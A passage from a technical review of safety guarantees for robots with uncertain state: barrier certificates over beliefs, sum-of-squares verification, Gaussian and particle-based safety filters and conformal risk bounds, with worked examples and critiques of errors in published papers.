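Cosner and colleagues assume that the controller knows the state, but their proof uses only the Markov property, which the belief also has under a fixed policy. For a limit on the probability of being unsafe, no correction is necessary, because the posteriors average to the predicted belief, so the mean of $h$ over the posteriors equals $h$ at the predicted belief. The condition $\alpha(r) = 0.9r$ corresponds to $q = 0.1$, which bounds the probability that the rover's belief leaves the safe set in one step at 90% (the true value is 13.2%). With $q = 0.9974$, a rover that starts with zero probability of being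 unsafe may reach a predicted probability of about 0.0025 over 20 steps, the same mission risk as in the calculation with absorbing states.

Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, extend the bound to linear systems with Gaussian noise and a Kalman filter. They shrink the safe set to allow for estimation errors up to a chosen size. The mission risk is then at most the probability that the estimate leaves the smaller set plus the probability that the error ever exceeds the chosen size. If these probabilities are 3% and 2%, the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 95%. They assume the inputs satisfy the barrier condition at every step but don't prove that such inputs always exist, so the designer still needs a backup or an invariant set.

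A correct mission limit can also lead to strange plans, because the planner may use up the permitted risk to reduce expected cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quadcopter, which uses no more battery once it crashes. If an ordinary flight uses 100 units of energy and has a 1% risk, a planner with a 5% limit can save almost 4 units on average by deliberately crashing at take-off in 4% of runs. The self-destructing rover of Ho and colleagues exploited a limit on expected cost in much the same way. Schmid and colleagues remove the incentive by minimising the expected cost of the safe runs only. They show that the resulting problem is still a constrained decision process on an enlarged state, and for continuous states they bound how much safety a grid approximation can lose.

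## Certificates computed before deployment

A filter that checks actions during a run may detect a problem only when no safe action is left. Before deployment, a designer can compute a certificate, which is a function of the belief used to prove that no run can reach an unsafe belief. In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi and colleagues search for such functions by optimising over polynomials, so they don't need a grid over the belief space. Vahs and colleagues point out that this work verifies behaviour but doesn't produce a controller.

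### Beliefs as a switched system

Ahmadi and colleagues write the belief update as $b_t = f_a(b_{t-1}, o_t)$, with a separate function $f_a$ for each action. This is a switched system, meaning one that jumps between several sets of dynamics, or modes. The action selects the mode, and the observation is an outside input. Without a policy, a proof has to cover every possible sequence of actions. A fixed policy divides the belief space into regions with one action each, so the belief determines the mode. In the journal version, Ahmadi and colleagues (2020) add that a Kalman filter has the same form, with a mean and a covariance as its belief.

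A variant of the rover gives a system small enough to analyse by hand. Each step takes the rover from firm ground into soft sand with probability 0.04, and a rover in sand gets out with probability 0.8. The alarm is right nine times out of ten, as before. If $x$ is the probability of being in sand, one step changes it to

$$f_{\text{alarm}}(x) = \frac{0.036 + 0.144x}{0.132 + 0.128x}, \qquad f_{\text{silence}}(x) = \frac{0.004 + 0.016x}{0.868 - 0.128x}$$

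### An outer bound on the reachable beliefs

Ahmadi and colleagues enclose the reachable beliefs, which point-based planners have to sample, with a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to show that a system settles down. They look for a function $V$ such that the starting belief lies in the set $\mathcal{V} = \{b : V(b) \le 1\}$ and

$$V(f_a(b, o)) < V(b) \quad \text{for every action, every observation and every } b \in \mathcal{V}$$

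Since $V$ only falls, the belief can never cross the level 1, so $\mathcal{V}$ contains every reachable belief.

No continuous function meets this condition. The set $\mathcal{V}$ is closed and bounded, so a continuous $V$ has a minimum there, at some belief $b^*$. The condition requires the next belief, which is also in $\mathcal{V}$, to have a lower value, and this contradicts the choice of $b^*$. The theorem is true, but no polynomial satisfies its condition, and the method searches only polynomials. The journal version keeps the strict inequality, so it has the same problem. It renames $V$ "Lyapunov-like" because $V$ need not be zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere.

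Replacing $<$ with $\le$ repairs the proof, which only requires $V(b_t) \le V(b_0) \le 1$, but the new condition is often too strong for a polynomial. Repeated alarms drive the sandy rover's belief towards 0.579 from any start, and repeated silences drive it towards 0.0047. If $V$ never rises, its values at these two beliefs must be equal, because the rover's belief can get arbitrarily close to either one from the other. The same holds for the infinitely many beliefs on the way up from 0.0047 to 0.579, and a polynomial in one variable that takes the same value at infinitely many points is constant. A constant $V$ only shows that the belief stays somewhere in the belief simplex.

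A weaker condition avoids this. The bound is valid if $V(f_a(b,o)) \le 1$ whenever $V(b) \le 1$, so $V$ may rise and fall inside the set as long as it does not exceed 1.

### A barrier certificate by hand

For a safety limit, Ahmadi and colleagues use a barrier certificate $B(t, b)$, which separates the starting beliefs from the unsafe ones. If the probability of an unsafe state must be at most $\lambda$ at time $\tau$, the conditions are:

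- $B(\tau, b) > 0$ for every belief that breaks the limit
- $B(0, b_0) < 0$ for every starting belief
- $B(t, f_a(b, o)) \le B(t-1, b)$ for every action, observation, belief and time up to $\tau$

The value starts below zero and never rises, so it can't be positive at time $\tau$. This theorem is sound, and it is less restrictive than the condition on $V$ because $B$ may depend on time. A companion result limits accumulated cost by giving each time step its own share of a total budget.

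For a guarantee without a time limit, the weaker kind of condition works better. Take $B(x) = x - 0.6$ for the sandy rover. The aim is to show that a belief with $x \le 0.6$ leads only to beliefs with $x \le 0.6$. Multiplying $B$ after an alarm by the positive denominator of the update, and changing the sign, gives

$$-(0.132 + 0.128x)\, B(f_{\text{alarm}}(x)) = 0.0432 - 0.0672x = 0.0672\,(0.6 - x) + 0.00288$$

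Both terms on the right are non-negative when $x \le 0.6$, so $B$ is still negative after the alarm. For silence, the same steps give $0.0928\,(0.6 - x) + 0.46112$, which is also positive. If a rover starts with $x \le 0.6$, its belief that it is in sand therefore never rises above 0.6, however many alarms sound. With $h = -B$, this proves the online barrier check for all beliefs at once.

The certificate is nearly as tight as possible, since repeated alarms push the belief to 0.579. But it covers every posterior, including those after very unlikely sequences, whereas in the long run the rover is in sand only 4.8% of the time. For the original rover, which never leaves the unsafe state, no limit below 1 holds over an unlimited run of advances, because enough alarms push the belief arbitrarily close to certainty.

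### From Bayes' rule to sums of squares

With more states, a computer has to find both the certificate and the proof. Bayes' rule makes this possible because each new probability is a ratio of two linear functions of the old belief, $M_a(b,o)/N_a(b,o)$. If $B$ is a polynomial of degree $d$, multiplying by $N_a^d$ removes the fractions, and the third condition becomes a polynomial inequality:

$$N_a(b,o)^d \left( B(t-1, b) - B\!\left(t, \tfrac{M_a(b,o)}{N_a(b,o)}\right) \right) \ge 0$$

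Checking whether a general polynomial is non-negative is hard, so the method tries to write it as a sum of squares of other polynomials, which can't be negative. If $m(b)$ lists all products of the variables up to a suitable degree, a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $m(b)^\top Q\, m(b)$ for some matrix $Q$ without negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, a standard kind of convex optimisation, finds $Q$ and the coefficients of $B$ together, if they exist. The conditions include the inequalities that describe the unsafe set, each with a multiplier, as with $0.6 - x$ above.

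The weaker condition multiplies an unknown certificate by an unknown multiplier, so the problem is no longer convex. A designer has to fix one of the two while solving for the other.

The published program also has a plus sign where it needs a minus, in the term that restricts the first condition to unsafe beliefs. As printed, the condition requires $B$ to be positive on the beliefs that *satisfy* the limit, so a solution would prove that the unsafe probability is above $\lambda$.

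The size of $Q$ sets the practical limit of the method. For $n$ states and degree $d$, the condition has degree $2d$ and $Q$ has $\binom{n-1+d}{d}$ rows, leaving out time as a variable:

| States | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 16 | 16 | 136 | 3,876 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 4,421,275 |

There is one such matrix for every pair of action and observation. For a fixed degree, the matrix size grows polynomially with the number of states, much more slowly than a fine grid, but the number of joint states multiplies with each robot added to a team. Ahmadi and colleagues reduce the work by allowing only matrices in which each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values in the rest of its row. Linear programming can then replace semidefinite programming, although it may miss certificates that exist. A failed search does not prove that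 a system is unsafe, because a higher degree might have succeeded.

### Splitting the certificate

Ahmadi and colleagues propose handling many actions with one certificate $B_a$ per action, so that separate computers can search for them in parallel. However, their theorem requires that each $B_a$ not increase under *any* action, so each is a complete certificate by itself and the designer could stop after finding the first. The same split is more useful for the Lyapunov bounds, because the intersection of several complete bounds can be smaller than any one of them.

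Dividing the work among the functions would mean using $B_a$ only when $a$ is the next action, and requiring $B_{a'}(t, f_a(b,o)) \le B_a(t-1, b)$ for every pair of actions $a$ and $a'$. The functions could then be simpler, but the computers could no longer search for them independently.

The split for a fixed policy has a more serious fault. It uses one function $B_i$ per region of the belief space and compares each function only with itself, even when the belief moves to another region. Suppose a rover without an alarm stands at a cliff, and advancing is certain to take it over the edge. Its policy is to advance while its probability of being unsafe is at most 0.5 and to stay put otherwise, and the limit on that probability is 0.8. The functions $B_1 = -1$ and $B_2 = b(\text{unsafe}) - 0.7$ meet all the published conditions. The theorem therefore implies that the policy is safe, but the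 rover falls at the first step. The journal version repeats the theorem. A correct version must compare $B_i$ before a step with $B_j$ after it whenever the belief can move from region $i$ to region $j$.

### The published examples

In the first example, a website decides when to show adverts during a live stream. The viewer's interest is low, medium or high, and the website observes only whether the number of likes is low, medium or high. Ahmadi and colleagues ask whether the website, starting from equal probabilities, can ever become certain that interest is high. Their bound rules this out at degree three but not at degree one. The program printed for this example contains a multiplier that forces a strict fall at almost every belief inside the bound, so the objection about the lowest value applies again.

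A short calculation nevertheless proves the conclusion. The posterior probability of high interest is a ratio of linear functions, so it is largest at a corner of the simplex. The most favourable case, certain high interest with no advert and many likes, gives 0.924, so the website's belief in high interest can never exceed that value after an update.

The second example is a teaching algorithm that guides a learner through 16 hypotheses on a 4 by 4 lattice. In each trial, the algorithm picks one of 16 examples, and the learner receives one of two labels. Ahmadi and colleagues look for the smallest number of trials after which the probability of the target hypothesis provably reaches a required level. They compare a greedy algorithm, Myopic, with Ada-L, which steers the learner through intermediate hypotheses. All certificates have degree 2.

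| Target | Algorithm | Required probability | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | Myopic | 0.6 | 9 |
| (3,3) | Myopic | 0.8 | 11 |
| (3,3) | Ada-L | 0.8 | 6 |
| (3,3) | Ada-L | 0.9 | 7 |
| (3,4) | Myopic | 0.55 | 15 |
| (3,4) | Myopic | 0.8 | no certificate |
| (3,4) | Ada-L | 0.8 | 9 |
| (3,4) | Ada-L | 0.9 | 10 |

These certificates rely on the faulty theorem about regions, so their numbers are unproven. Simulations also indicate that Myopic is the worse teacher, which the missing certificate alone wouldn't show.

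*Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2018) covers probabilities that the designer knows only as intervals. An unknown probability $\theta$ between $l$ and $u$ satisfies $(\theta - l)(\theta - u) \le 0$, so it becomes one more variable with a polynomial constraint, and a certificate has to hold for all its values. In the paper's simulation, a Mars rover on a 4 by 4 grid uses an inaccurate sensor to tell whether each of two rocks is worth sampling. The rover must also keep the probability of sliding off a dune within 10%. The table compares the certified lower bounds on the probability of judging the rocks correctly with the worst case that conventional model checkers found. The last two rows are for a policy that drives closer before measuring.

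| Judgement | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Model checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rocks, step 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Both rocks, step 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| First rock, step 10 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Second rock, step 20 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Every bound is on the correct side of the model checkers' value, and the gap shrinks as the degree rises. This is the best evidence that the method works, though the problem is small enough for the model checkers to solve without it.

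Limits on every posterior suit privacy problems particularly well, because the harm lies in what an observer comes to believe. In *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates*, Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues (2018) consider an intruder who watches a company's purchases and the intervals between them to infer whether its stock is at one of two secret levels. They report that a certificate of degree 2 proves the intruder's confidence never exceeds 0.93, and that one of degree 10, which took 27 seconds to compute, lowers this limit to 0.69.

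These bounds are wrong for the model as printed. Its three starting probabilities add up to 0.5 instead of 1, but the bounds remain wrong whether one doubles all three or raises the first to 0.6. In both cases, two purchases of the second type, each with a long interval, bring the intruder's confidence to 0.94. The printed certificate of degree 2 is also positive at every belief, although it should be negative at the starting one. For an intruder who sees only the purchases, the paper reports a limit of 0.42, but a single purchase of either type makes a secret level at least 65% likely. A designer can catch such errors with little computation by substituting the starting belief into the certificate and simulating a few steps.

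### Continuous states and networks

A belief over continuous states generally has infinitely many dimensions, so a polynomial in its probabilities can no longer be used. Jahanshahi, Lavaei, Zamani and co-authors instead combine barrier functions with an estimator. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) lists this work among methods built on beliefs or estimated states.

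The designer treats the true state $x$ and its estimate $\hat x$ as one larger system. The controller sees only $\hat x$, but the certificate $B(x, \hat x)$ may depend on both. Suppose $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, starts at no more than $\gamma$, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average. Then the probability of ever being unsafe within $T$ steps is at most $\gamma + cT$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $c = 0.002$, this is 5% over 20 steps. The bound applies to the true state over the whole mission, so an unlikely posterior that gives unsafe states high probability doesn't invalidate it. However, the designer has to know how the estimator's errors behave, and the bound grows with mission length.

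For a network, the designer computes a local function for each subsystem and limits how strongly neighbours affect each other. If every loop of influences weakens a disturbance as it passes round (a small-gain condition), the local functions combine into a certificate for the whole network. For ten cars, each with a position, a speed and an estimate of both, a single polynomial of degree 4 in all 40 variables has 135,751 coefficients, while ten local ones have 70 each. This decomposition depends on weak coupling and may not exist for a tightly coupled team.

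### Supermartingales and learned certificates

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Supermartingale certificates average over chance events, whereas a barrier certificate of the kind above must hold after every observation. The difference is large for beliefs. If the sandy rover's predicted probability of being in sand, averaged over alarms, starts below 4.8%, it stays below 4.8%, compared with 57.9% for the worst posterior.

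Recent work on these certificates mostly assumes that the controller sees the state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* how reinforcement learning could supply the certificates. They reward a policy for reaching its goal and prove that, under suitable conditions, a constant minus the expected discounted reward is a valid certificate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an expected time to the goal of at most 50 steps, this certificate falls by at least 0.0061 per step on average. The theorem covers continuous states, so in principle a designer could apply it to beliefs. But it certifies only requirements that hold with probability one, and the experiments use finite grid worlds with visible states.

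*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats unknown parameters as part of the state. This resembles partial observability, but its strategies may depend on the parameters' values, which a controller couldn't use if they were hidden. Jing and Nakahira do include a hidden variable, such as a child behind a bus, but they assume that past observations add no information about it once the current visible state is known. Their controller therefore doesn't need to track a belief. Their difficulty is with the training data. If human drivers accelerate only when they see that the road is dry, the records contain no skids after accelerating, and a controller that can't see ice would wrongly learn that accelerating is safe.

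*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) uses a supermartingale over beliefs as a step in a proof, but doesn't compute it as a certificate. The supermartingale is the best probability of reaching a goal from the current belief.

Vahs and colleagues come closest to a learned certificate for beliefs. They use reinforcement learning to train a function that measures how far a robot is from knowing its position well enough, and give conditions under which the ideal value function is a valid Lyapunov function. If its expected value falls by at least $\eta$ per step until it is nearly zero, the robot gathers enough information within about $W_0/\eta$ steps on average, where $W_0$ is the starting value. They ran the controller in real time on a space-robotics platform with beliefs of more than 10,000 dimensions, far more than sum-of-squares programs can handle.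 However, the trained network only approximates the ideal value function. The certificate also covers only information gathering, and the safety guarantee comes from a separate filter that relies on sampling. None of these works from 2025 and 2026 verifies a learned safety certificate over a whole belief space.

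## Safety filters for Gaussian and particle beliefs

A drone can have infinitely many positions and speeds, so no finite list of probabilities describes its belief exactly. Robots usually store a summary instead, such as a mean and covariance matrix, which define a Gaussian distribution, or a few thousand possible states, which form a particle belief. Neither needs a grid, but the summary usually only approximates the true belief, so a safety guarantee has to allow for that error.

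### Keeping a Gaussian belief safe

In 2023, Vahs and colleagues designed a safety filter for robots that use an extended Kalman filter, which approximates nonlinear dynamics with a linear model around the mean. With $n$ state variables, the belief consists of $n(n+3)/2$ numbers. A quadrotor with 12 state variables needs 90 numbers, and a grid with ten values for each number would have $10^{90}$ points.

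Between measurements, the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ follow

$$\dot\mu = f(\mu) + g(\mu)u, \qquad \dot\Sigma = A\Sigma + \Sigma A^\top + Q$$

Here $u$ is the control, $f$ and $g$ define the robot's dynamics, $A$ is the Jacobian of the dynamics at the mean, and $Q$ is the strength of the random disturbances. Neither equation contains a random term, so the filter can calculate how each control will change the belief before the next measurement.

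The simplest safety requirement is that the robot stay on one side of a flat boundary, $a^\top x \ge \beta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a Gaussian belief, this is the same as $h(b) \ge 0$ with

$$h(b) = a^\top\mu - \beta - z_\delta \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}$$

where $z_\delta$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. Suppose a drone must not hit a wall, the limit is 1% and the variance of its position is 0.3 m². Then $z_\delta = 2.33$, the standard deviation is 0.55 m, and the estimated position must be at least 1.27 m from the wall.

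The filter takes the control $u_{\text{ref}}$ that the robot's ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as possible:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(b, u) \ge -h(b)$$

The constraint is the continuous-time version of the barrier condition. It is linear in $u$, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. If the drone's control sets its speed and the variance grows by 0.1 m² per second, the constraint limits the speed towards the wall to $h - 0.21$ metres per second. At $h = 0$ the drone has to back away at 0.21 m/s or more, because its growing uncertainty makes standing still too risky.

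Vahs and colleagues write that infeasibility is not an issue for their filter. This is true for a single wall if the controls are unbounded. But if two walls are 2 m apart and the probability of hitting each is limited to 1%, no position or control can satisfy both limits once the standard deviation exceeds 0.43 m. A drone that loses its position sensor will eventually exceed that standard deviation.

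### Measurements that push the belief out

A measurement shifts the mean by a random amount that is zero on average, and it reduces the covariance by an amount known in advance. Suppose the drone is at its limit of 1.27 m and measures its position with a noise variance of 0.1 m². The measurement halves its standard deviation to 0.27 m, so the required distance falls to 0.64 m. The shift in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.47 m. The belief leaves the safe set only if the mean moves more than 0.64 m towards the wall, and the probability of this is 9%.

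For a drone at its limit, this probability rises as the sensor gets worse. With a perfect sensor it is 1%, the risk that the drone has already accepted. With a noise variance of 1 m² it is about 28%, and it approaches 50% as the noise increases further. A poor sensor moves the belief only slightly, but it also barely reduces the required distance, so almost any shift towards the wall breaks the limit.

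Vahs and colleagues also calculate how much to shrink the safe set so that a measurement pushes the belief out with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the drone has to stay 0.47 m farther from the wall. If a measurement does push the belief out, the filter steers it back, but the risk is above the limit until it returns.

The filter was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that receives ten measurements a second. The robot drives round an obstacle and must keep its collision risk at or below 1% at each moment.

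| Controller | Collisions in 100 runs | Beliefs outside the safe set | Computing time per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stochastic barrier filter | 3 | 6.52% | 0.8 ms |
| Chance-constrained MPC | 3 | 0.78% | 350 ms |
| Belief filter without extra margin | 1 | 0.42% | 0.8 ms |
| Belief filter with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | 0 | 0% | 1.7 ms |

The difference in speed is clear, but 100 runs are too few to show a clear difference in collisions, because a controller with a true collision rate of 3% would have a 5% chance of completing them all without a collision. MPC reached the goal sooner (3.35 seconds against 4.16) with less than half the control effort, since it plans ahead and the filter only reacts.

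A real quadrotor using the belief filter made 20 flights in a U-shaped corridor with changing sensor quality and had no collisions. A filter that used only the mean failed to keep the quadrotor within its limits. Because the belief filter was cautious, the quadrotor stopped in front of an obstacle, took 5 to 10 seconds to move slowly around it, and never used the narrower gap on the other side.

### Sensor noise that depends on the state

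The 2023 filter assumes that the sensor is equally noisy everywhere, but the error of a camera-based sensor often depends on where the robot is. In *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, Walia, Black and colleagues (2025) model the reading as $(1+p)\,\ell(x) + v$, where $\ell(x)$ is the correct reading and $p$ and $v$ are random, so larger readings tend to have larger errors. They use a generalised Kalman filter, which gives these readings less weight, and recalculate the probability that a measurement moves the belief out of the safe set.

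In a simulated task, a robot had to approach position 5 without crossing it. With the ordinary Kalman filter, the robot got no further than 4.64, although its estimated position reached 5.004, which broke the limit. With the generalised filter, it reached 4.96. In a second task, a vehicle following a curve received one measurement every ten seconds. It failed in 13.8% of runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the generalised filter.

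These tests partly measure the effect of sensor bias, which is a simpler problem than state-dependent noise. In both tasks, $p$ had a mean of 0.1, so the readings were 10% too high on average, and the ordinary filter did not correct for this. In the first task, the random part of $p$ was a hundred times smaller than this bias. An ordinary Kalman filter with a rescaled sensor model would have removed most of the error.

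Walia and colleagues also replace $z_\delta$ with a factor based on the conditional value at risk. The resulting limit is stricter than the probability limit, although they describe the two as equivalent. At a risk level of 0.1%, the factor is 3.37 instead of 3.09, so the robot keeps about 9% more distance than the probability limit requires.

### Plans that are safe between measurements

A filter corrects one control at a time, whereas a Gaussian belief tree planner searches for a complete plan before the robot moves. The planner repeatedly picks a random Gaussian belief, finds the most similar belief already in the tree, applies a random control from there, and keeps the new branch if it is safe enough. Earlier versions checked only the beliefs at the ends of a branch. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (Mazouz, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also checks the motion between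 them, where a robot may cut the corner of an obstacle.

The robot's future measurements are unknown at planning time, so the planner tracks two covariances. $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the error in the robot's estimate, and $\Lambda$ is the covariance of possible estimates around the planned path. A measurement moves uncertainty from $\Sigma$ to $\Lambda$ and leaves their sum unchanged, which is the Gaussian form of the rule that posteriors average to the predicted belief. In the drone example, $\Sigma$ falls from 0.3 to 0.075 m² and $\Lambda$ rises by 0.225 m². Feedback then reduces $\Lambda$, because the robot can steer back when its estimate strays from the path.

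The safety check applies the function $h$ with the total covariance $\Sigma + \Lambda$ and divides the permitted risk equally among all obstacles and control limits. The theorem covers every moment of a branch, but the program checks the condition only at closely spaced times. Mazouz and colleagues note that the result is exact at those times and approximate between them. The planner therefore avoids a grid over beliefs but still uses one over time.

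They generated 100 plans for each test environment and simulated them 5,000 times, with a risk limit of 10% at each moment. The table gives the results for one of the two search methods; the other's results were almost the same.

| Environment | Success, continuous check | Success, check at ends only | Risk limit met, continuous check | Risk limit met, check at ends only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
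| 4 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 6 (narrow passage) | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

Planning took about the same time with either check, for example 8.3 seconds with the continuous one and 9.0 without it in environment 6. The 0.91 in the narrow passage shows that the check still misses some violations, because with an exact check the planner would meet the risk limit every time. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the barrier condition from that of the closely spaced checks, so testing $h \ge 0$ at the same times might have worked just as well.

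### Particles and moving objects

A Gaussian has a single peak, so it can't represent the belief that a robot may be in either of two similar corridors, but a set of particles can. To predict, the robot moves each particle according to its motion model, with separately simulated noise. When a measurement arrives, the robot weights each particle by the probability that the particle's state would produce that measurement, then resamples by drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

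*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) uses particles to represent the position of a moving object, such as another underwater vehicle, and assumes that the robot knows its own state. The filter calculates the safety margin for every particle and derives a cautious estimate of the margin's worst values. It needs at least 29 particles to give 95% confidence that a positive estimate means a collision risk of at most 10%, since $0.9^{29} < 0.05$. In simulations of tracking and collision avoidance, it computed about 1,000 controls a second.

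The same paper gives a correction for errors in the belief. If the estimated probability of any low margin may be too small by up to $\ell$, the designer replaces the risk limit $\tau$ with $\tau - \ell$. With $\tau = 10\%$ and $\ell = 5\%$, the minimum number of particles rises from 29 to 59. For the conditional value at risk, however, the printed correction has the wrong sign, so the estimate becomes less conservative as $\ell$ grows.

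Often the robot doesn't know how many objects there are. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses particles whose weights add up to the expected number of objects. If the objects are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that none is dangerously close is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the expected number in the danger zone. A 5% risk limit therefore requires $m \le 0.0513$. With three expected objects and 3,000 particles, each particle has a weight of 0.001, so at most 51 may be in the danger zone. The filter ignores the 51 particles with the smallest margins and applies a barrier function to the rest.

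Computing each control took less than 5 milliseconds on average. In a test tank, an operator steered an underwater robot while ignoring wooden slats and a second moving vehicle, and the filter changed the commands to keep the robot away from them. The paper gives an explicit condition under which the belief stays in the safe set after a measurement, so the designer can check this instead of assuming it.

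### The conformal lemma

The particle filters above limit the risk at each single moment. To limit the risk over a whole interval between measurements, Vahs and colleagues turned in 2026 to conformal prediction. Suppose $Z^{(1)}, \dots, Z^{(k)}$ and $Z$ are independent numbers from the same distribution, and the first $k$ are sorted from smallest to largest. The basic lemma says that

$$P\big(Z \le Z^{(r)}\big) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{with} \quad r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

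The bound holds because, without ties, the new number is equally likely to take any of the $k+1$ places in the combined ranking, whatever the shape of the distribution. It is therefore among the lowest $r$ with probability $r/(k+1)$. If $r$ is greater than $k$, the sample is too small to give a finite bound, so $k$ must be at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 19 for $\delta = 5\%$ and 99 for $\delta = 1\%$.

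The probability in the lemma is an average over all the samples that could have been drawn. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) call this a marginal guarantee in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*. An unlucky sample can still produce a bound that is much too low. Because the guarantee holds only on average, a 10% limit needs only 9 particles here, compared with 29 for the filter whose bound holds with 95% confidence for the particular sample drawn.

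### A filter for whole intervals

The method of Vahs and colleagues is for a robot that must reach a goal region and avoid an unsafe one without knowing its starting position. It has the following steps:

1. The robot stacks all $N$ particles into one long vector, which serves as the belief. Every particle moves under the same control.
2. For each particle, it records the smallest safety margin $h_x$ since the last measurement. This running minimum is negative if the particle has been unsafe at any time in the interval.
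3. It ranks the particles by their running minimum and selects the best $p = \lceil (N+1)(1-\bar\delta) \rceil$, where $\bar\delta$ is the permitted risk for the interval.
4. A quadratic program finds the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition for each of the $p$ selected particles.

If the program always has a solution, the selected particles stay safe throughout the interval. By the conformal lemma, the true state would then also stay safe with probability at least $1-\bar\delta$.

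The running minimum prevents the filter from exceeding the risk limit by letting different particles become unsafe at different times. With 1,000 particles and a limit of 1%, the filter may let 9 particles become unsafe. If it used only present margins, it could let 9 particles pass through the unsafe region now and another 9 a second later. With the running minimum, a particle that has been unsafe stays at the bottom of the ranking, so no more than 9 can become unsafe before the next measurement.

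### Gathering information

A safe robot may be too uncertain to make progress, so Vahs and colleagues add a second controller whose only task is to reduce uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by the radius of a ball around the mean that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and they use conformal prediction to find that radius. The usual entropy formula would not work because it gives $\log N$ for $N$ equally weighted particles, wherever the particles are. With 2,000 particles, it gives 7.6 even after the robot has found out exactly where it is.

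The robot counts as localised when this radius is small enough. A belief control Lyapunov function $W$ is positive for every belief in which the robot is not yet localised, and for each of these beliefs some control reduces the expected value of $W$ to at most $cW$, with $c < 1$. The robot selects the control closest to the one that leads straight to the goal, among those that achieve this reduction. The safety filter then corrects the selected control.

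Vahs and colleagues train $W$ by reinforcement learning, penalising every step and a large radius. The network processes each particle separately and combines the results by taking maxima, so the order of the particles does not matter. In a toy problem with two particles, they checked 10,000 random beliefs. The required reduction occurred for 98% of the beliefs that were not yet localised, and every simulated run ended with a localised belief.

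The two controllers can conflict. In one simulation, the shortest way to the goal led through the unsafe region, and the filter kept the robot safe but motionless until time ran out. In this case, it was enough to have the robot head for the greatest gain in information after a second without progress, but there is no proof that this always works.

### Simulations and hardware

In the Lightdark test, the robot moves along a line and gets its most accurate measurements at the edge of the unsafe region. In Antenna, it moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. The table shows how often, out of 100 runs, the robot reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both. The last two rows show results for tree-search planners that limit expected cost, with a planning step of 0.1 seconds.

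| Controller | Lightdark: reached / safe / both | Antenna: reached / safe / both |
|---|---|---|
| Goal controller alone | 0.51 / 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.33 |
| With safety filter | 0.51 / 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.05 / 0.98 / 0.05 |
| With information gathering | 1.00 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.41 / 0.40 |
| With both | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.95 |
| CPOMCPOW | 0.52 / 0.86 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
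| CPFT-DPW | 0.66 / 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.99 / 0.00 |

The filter makes the clearest difference when the robot also gathers information. It raises the share of safe runs from 3% to 100% in Lightdark and from 41% to 98% in Antenna. The comparison with the tree-search planners is less informative because they solve a different problem, maximising a reward for being near the goal. Vahs and colleagues also took the planners' settings from earlier work.

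In the third test, Bumper, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and its bump sensor is wrong 1% of the time. When the robot was required to make rapid progress in localisation, it reached the goal in 96% of runs, stayed safe in 97%, and travelled 7.2 metres on average. With a weaker requirement, it localised itself on the way to the goal and its average path fell to 4.2 metres, but only 88% of runs were safe.

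These rates are much better than the guarantee. In Bumper, the permitted risk was 10% per interval, because with a lower limit the robot would not have moved from its initial belief. A ten-second run with five measurements a second has 50 intervals, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a run of the maximum length is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

The hardware platform floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness and, as in Bumper, locates itself by touching walls. With 8,000 particles, the safety filter ran 50 times a second and the information-gathering controller 10 times a second. In one run, the platform bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again at 41 seconds to confirm its position at the goal. The paper reports individual runs but no failure rate for the hardware.

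### How many particles a mission needs

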